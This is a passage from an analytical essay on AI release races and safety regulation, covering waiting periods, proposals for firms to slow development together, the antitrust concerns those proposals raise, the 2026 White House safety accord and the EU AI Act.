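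In Qi's account, a waiting period makes things worse. A firm must announce that its system is finished, stop developing it and then wait for the regulator's review, so firms announce earlier. With a waiting period of 0.19, they announce at 0.19 instead of 0.38 and still release at 0.38, but the system's quality drops from 32% of the maximum to 17%.

This depends on development stopping during the review. Qi acknowledges that if firms could keep working, they would release at 0.57 instead, at 43% quality, and the waiting period would help.

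Even when development stops, Qi's payoffs don't produce the earlier announcement. The waiting period delays the leader's and the follower's profits equally, so it reduces both by the same proportion. Leading and following are still equally profitable at 0.38, so firms would announce then, with the same quality as without the rule, and release at 0.57. Qi's result therefore requires both a freeze on development and some other reason to announce early.

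If a regulator lets a firm change its system during the review, the firm can repair the faults that testers find, but it may release a different system from the one they examined. The regulator could allow repairs and then test the final version again, which would take some extra time but avoid approving an untested system.

### Can the firms agree to slow down?

An agreement between the firms could end the race without a regulator. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that a slowdown may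 be necessary but that it would be too risky for any company to start one alone.

Amodei went further on September 12 in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, he advocated slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

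The proposal is about how fast companies develop AI, while the release game is about when they sell it, but the incentives are similar. In the example with k = 0.8, a firm gains 0.035 by breaking an agreement to wait, so a larger penalty for early release would make waiting the better choice if the firm trusted its rival to wait too. A penalty above 0.085 would make waiting better even if the firm expected its rival to release early.

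Firms that agree on such penalties may be breaking competition law, which generally forbids rivals from jointly restricting what they sell. Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would require a waiver from US antitrust rules, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that both remarks soon became evidence in a lawsuit. Four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow AI, citing the companies' public statements. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers.

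The release game shows why subscribers might object to an agreement that benefits society. If the two firms in the example move from racing to waiting, with C = 1 and D = 4, the gains and losses are:

| Group | Change in expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Consumers | −0.45 |
| The two firms | +0.10 |
| People who would have suffered harm without compensation | +1.65 |

Consumers lose a period's use of systems that may have been safe, while the largest gain goes to people who may not be customers. If D were 1.2 instead of 4, the last figure would be only 0.11, and the agreement would do more harm than good. A court would need some estimate of D to tell a useful safety agreement from a harmful cartel.

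An exemption could be narrower than the one Amodei wants. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July that would let AI companies share information about threats. If the bill covered failed safety tests, firms that were already waiting to release could use the results to avoid releasing an unsafe system, but the bill would not by itself let them agree on a release date. An American waiver would also leave the companies exposed in Europe, where Constantin notes that they have nobody to ask for one.

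Critics doubt the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a structure for safety talks instead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning. The leading company gains the most if everyone slows down together, because it keeps its lead. The proposal could still be right, but the leader's interest in it is a reason to have someone else set the pace.

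Even an honest agreement between firms would serve their joint profit, so without adequate liability they might agree to release systems that society would want them to test or drop. A legal requirement to test would apply to every firm without any agreement between them. In June 2026, Anthropic released a proposal for a law on testing frontier models, alongside an essay by Amodei.

### What current rules require before release

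The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It had no dates at first. In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to these deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

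| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

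None of these steps is a condition of release. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and release a new model the next day, because the auditor has no deadline. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a large loophole in the accord's promise of independent assessment and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, but the question is fair when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

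In the release game, audits might raise the precision of the tests, β. That would help when firms wait once their tests are good enough, but it would not stop firms that race even with perfect tests. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding. A binding accord would work like the approval scheme of Guerreiro and colleagues only if release depended on the audit's result.

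The European Union's AI Act comes closer to that scheme for some products. It bans certain uses, provides for regulatory sandboxes and requires systems whose uses it classes as "high-risk" to pass an assessment before sale. Choi and colleagues suggest that such direct regulation may be necessary because governments have few measures for reducing k or ρ, and none of these measures removes a firm's fear that a rival will rush. They also note that the European Commission has proposed delaying parts of the Act until 2027.

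The Act treats the most powerful general-purpose models differently. Developers must evaluate them, including by simulating attacks, and must report serious incidents, but they don't need the Commission's approval before release. Qi's description of the Act's rules as a minimum standard that blocks release until a system meets it is therefore too strong for these models.

The European Commission's main powers apply once a model is on the market. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). Three percent of annual turnover is about 11 days of sales, so a firm that expected a larger gain from releasing early might accept the fine. It would probably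 worry more about losing access to the European market.

Qi summarises other governments' approaches. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill imposing safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. The law that replaced it in 2025 requires them to disclose information but not to test. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services to register and pass a security assessment before release. Of these rules, China's are the closest in form to required testing followed by approval. Whether they bring release dates closer to the social optimum depends on which risks the assessments cover, since testing for the wrong risks can delay a safe system and still let a dangerous one through.
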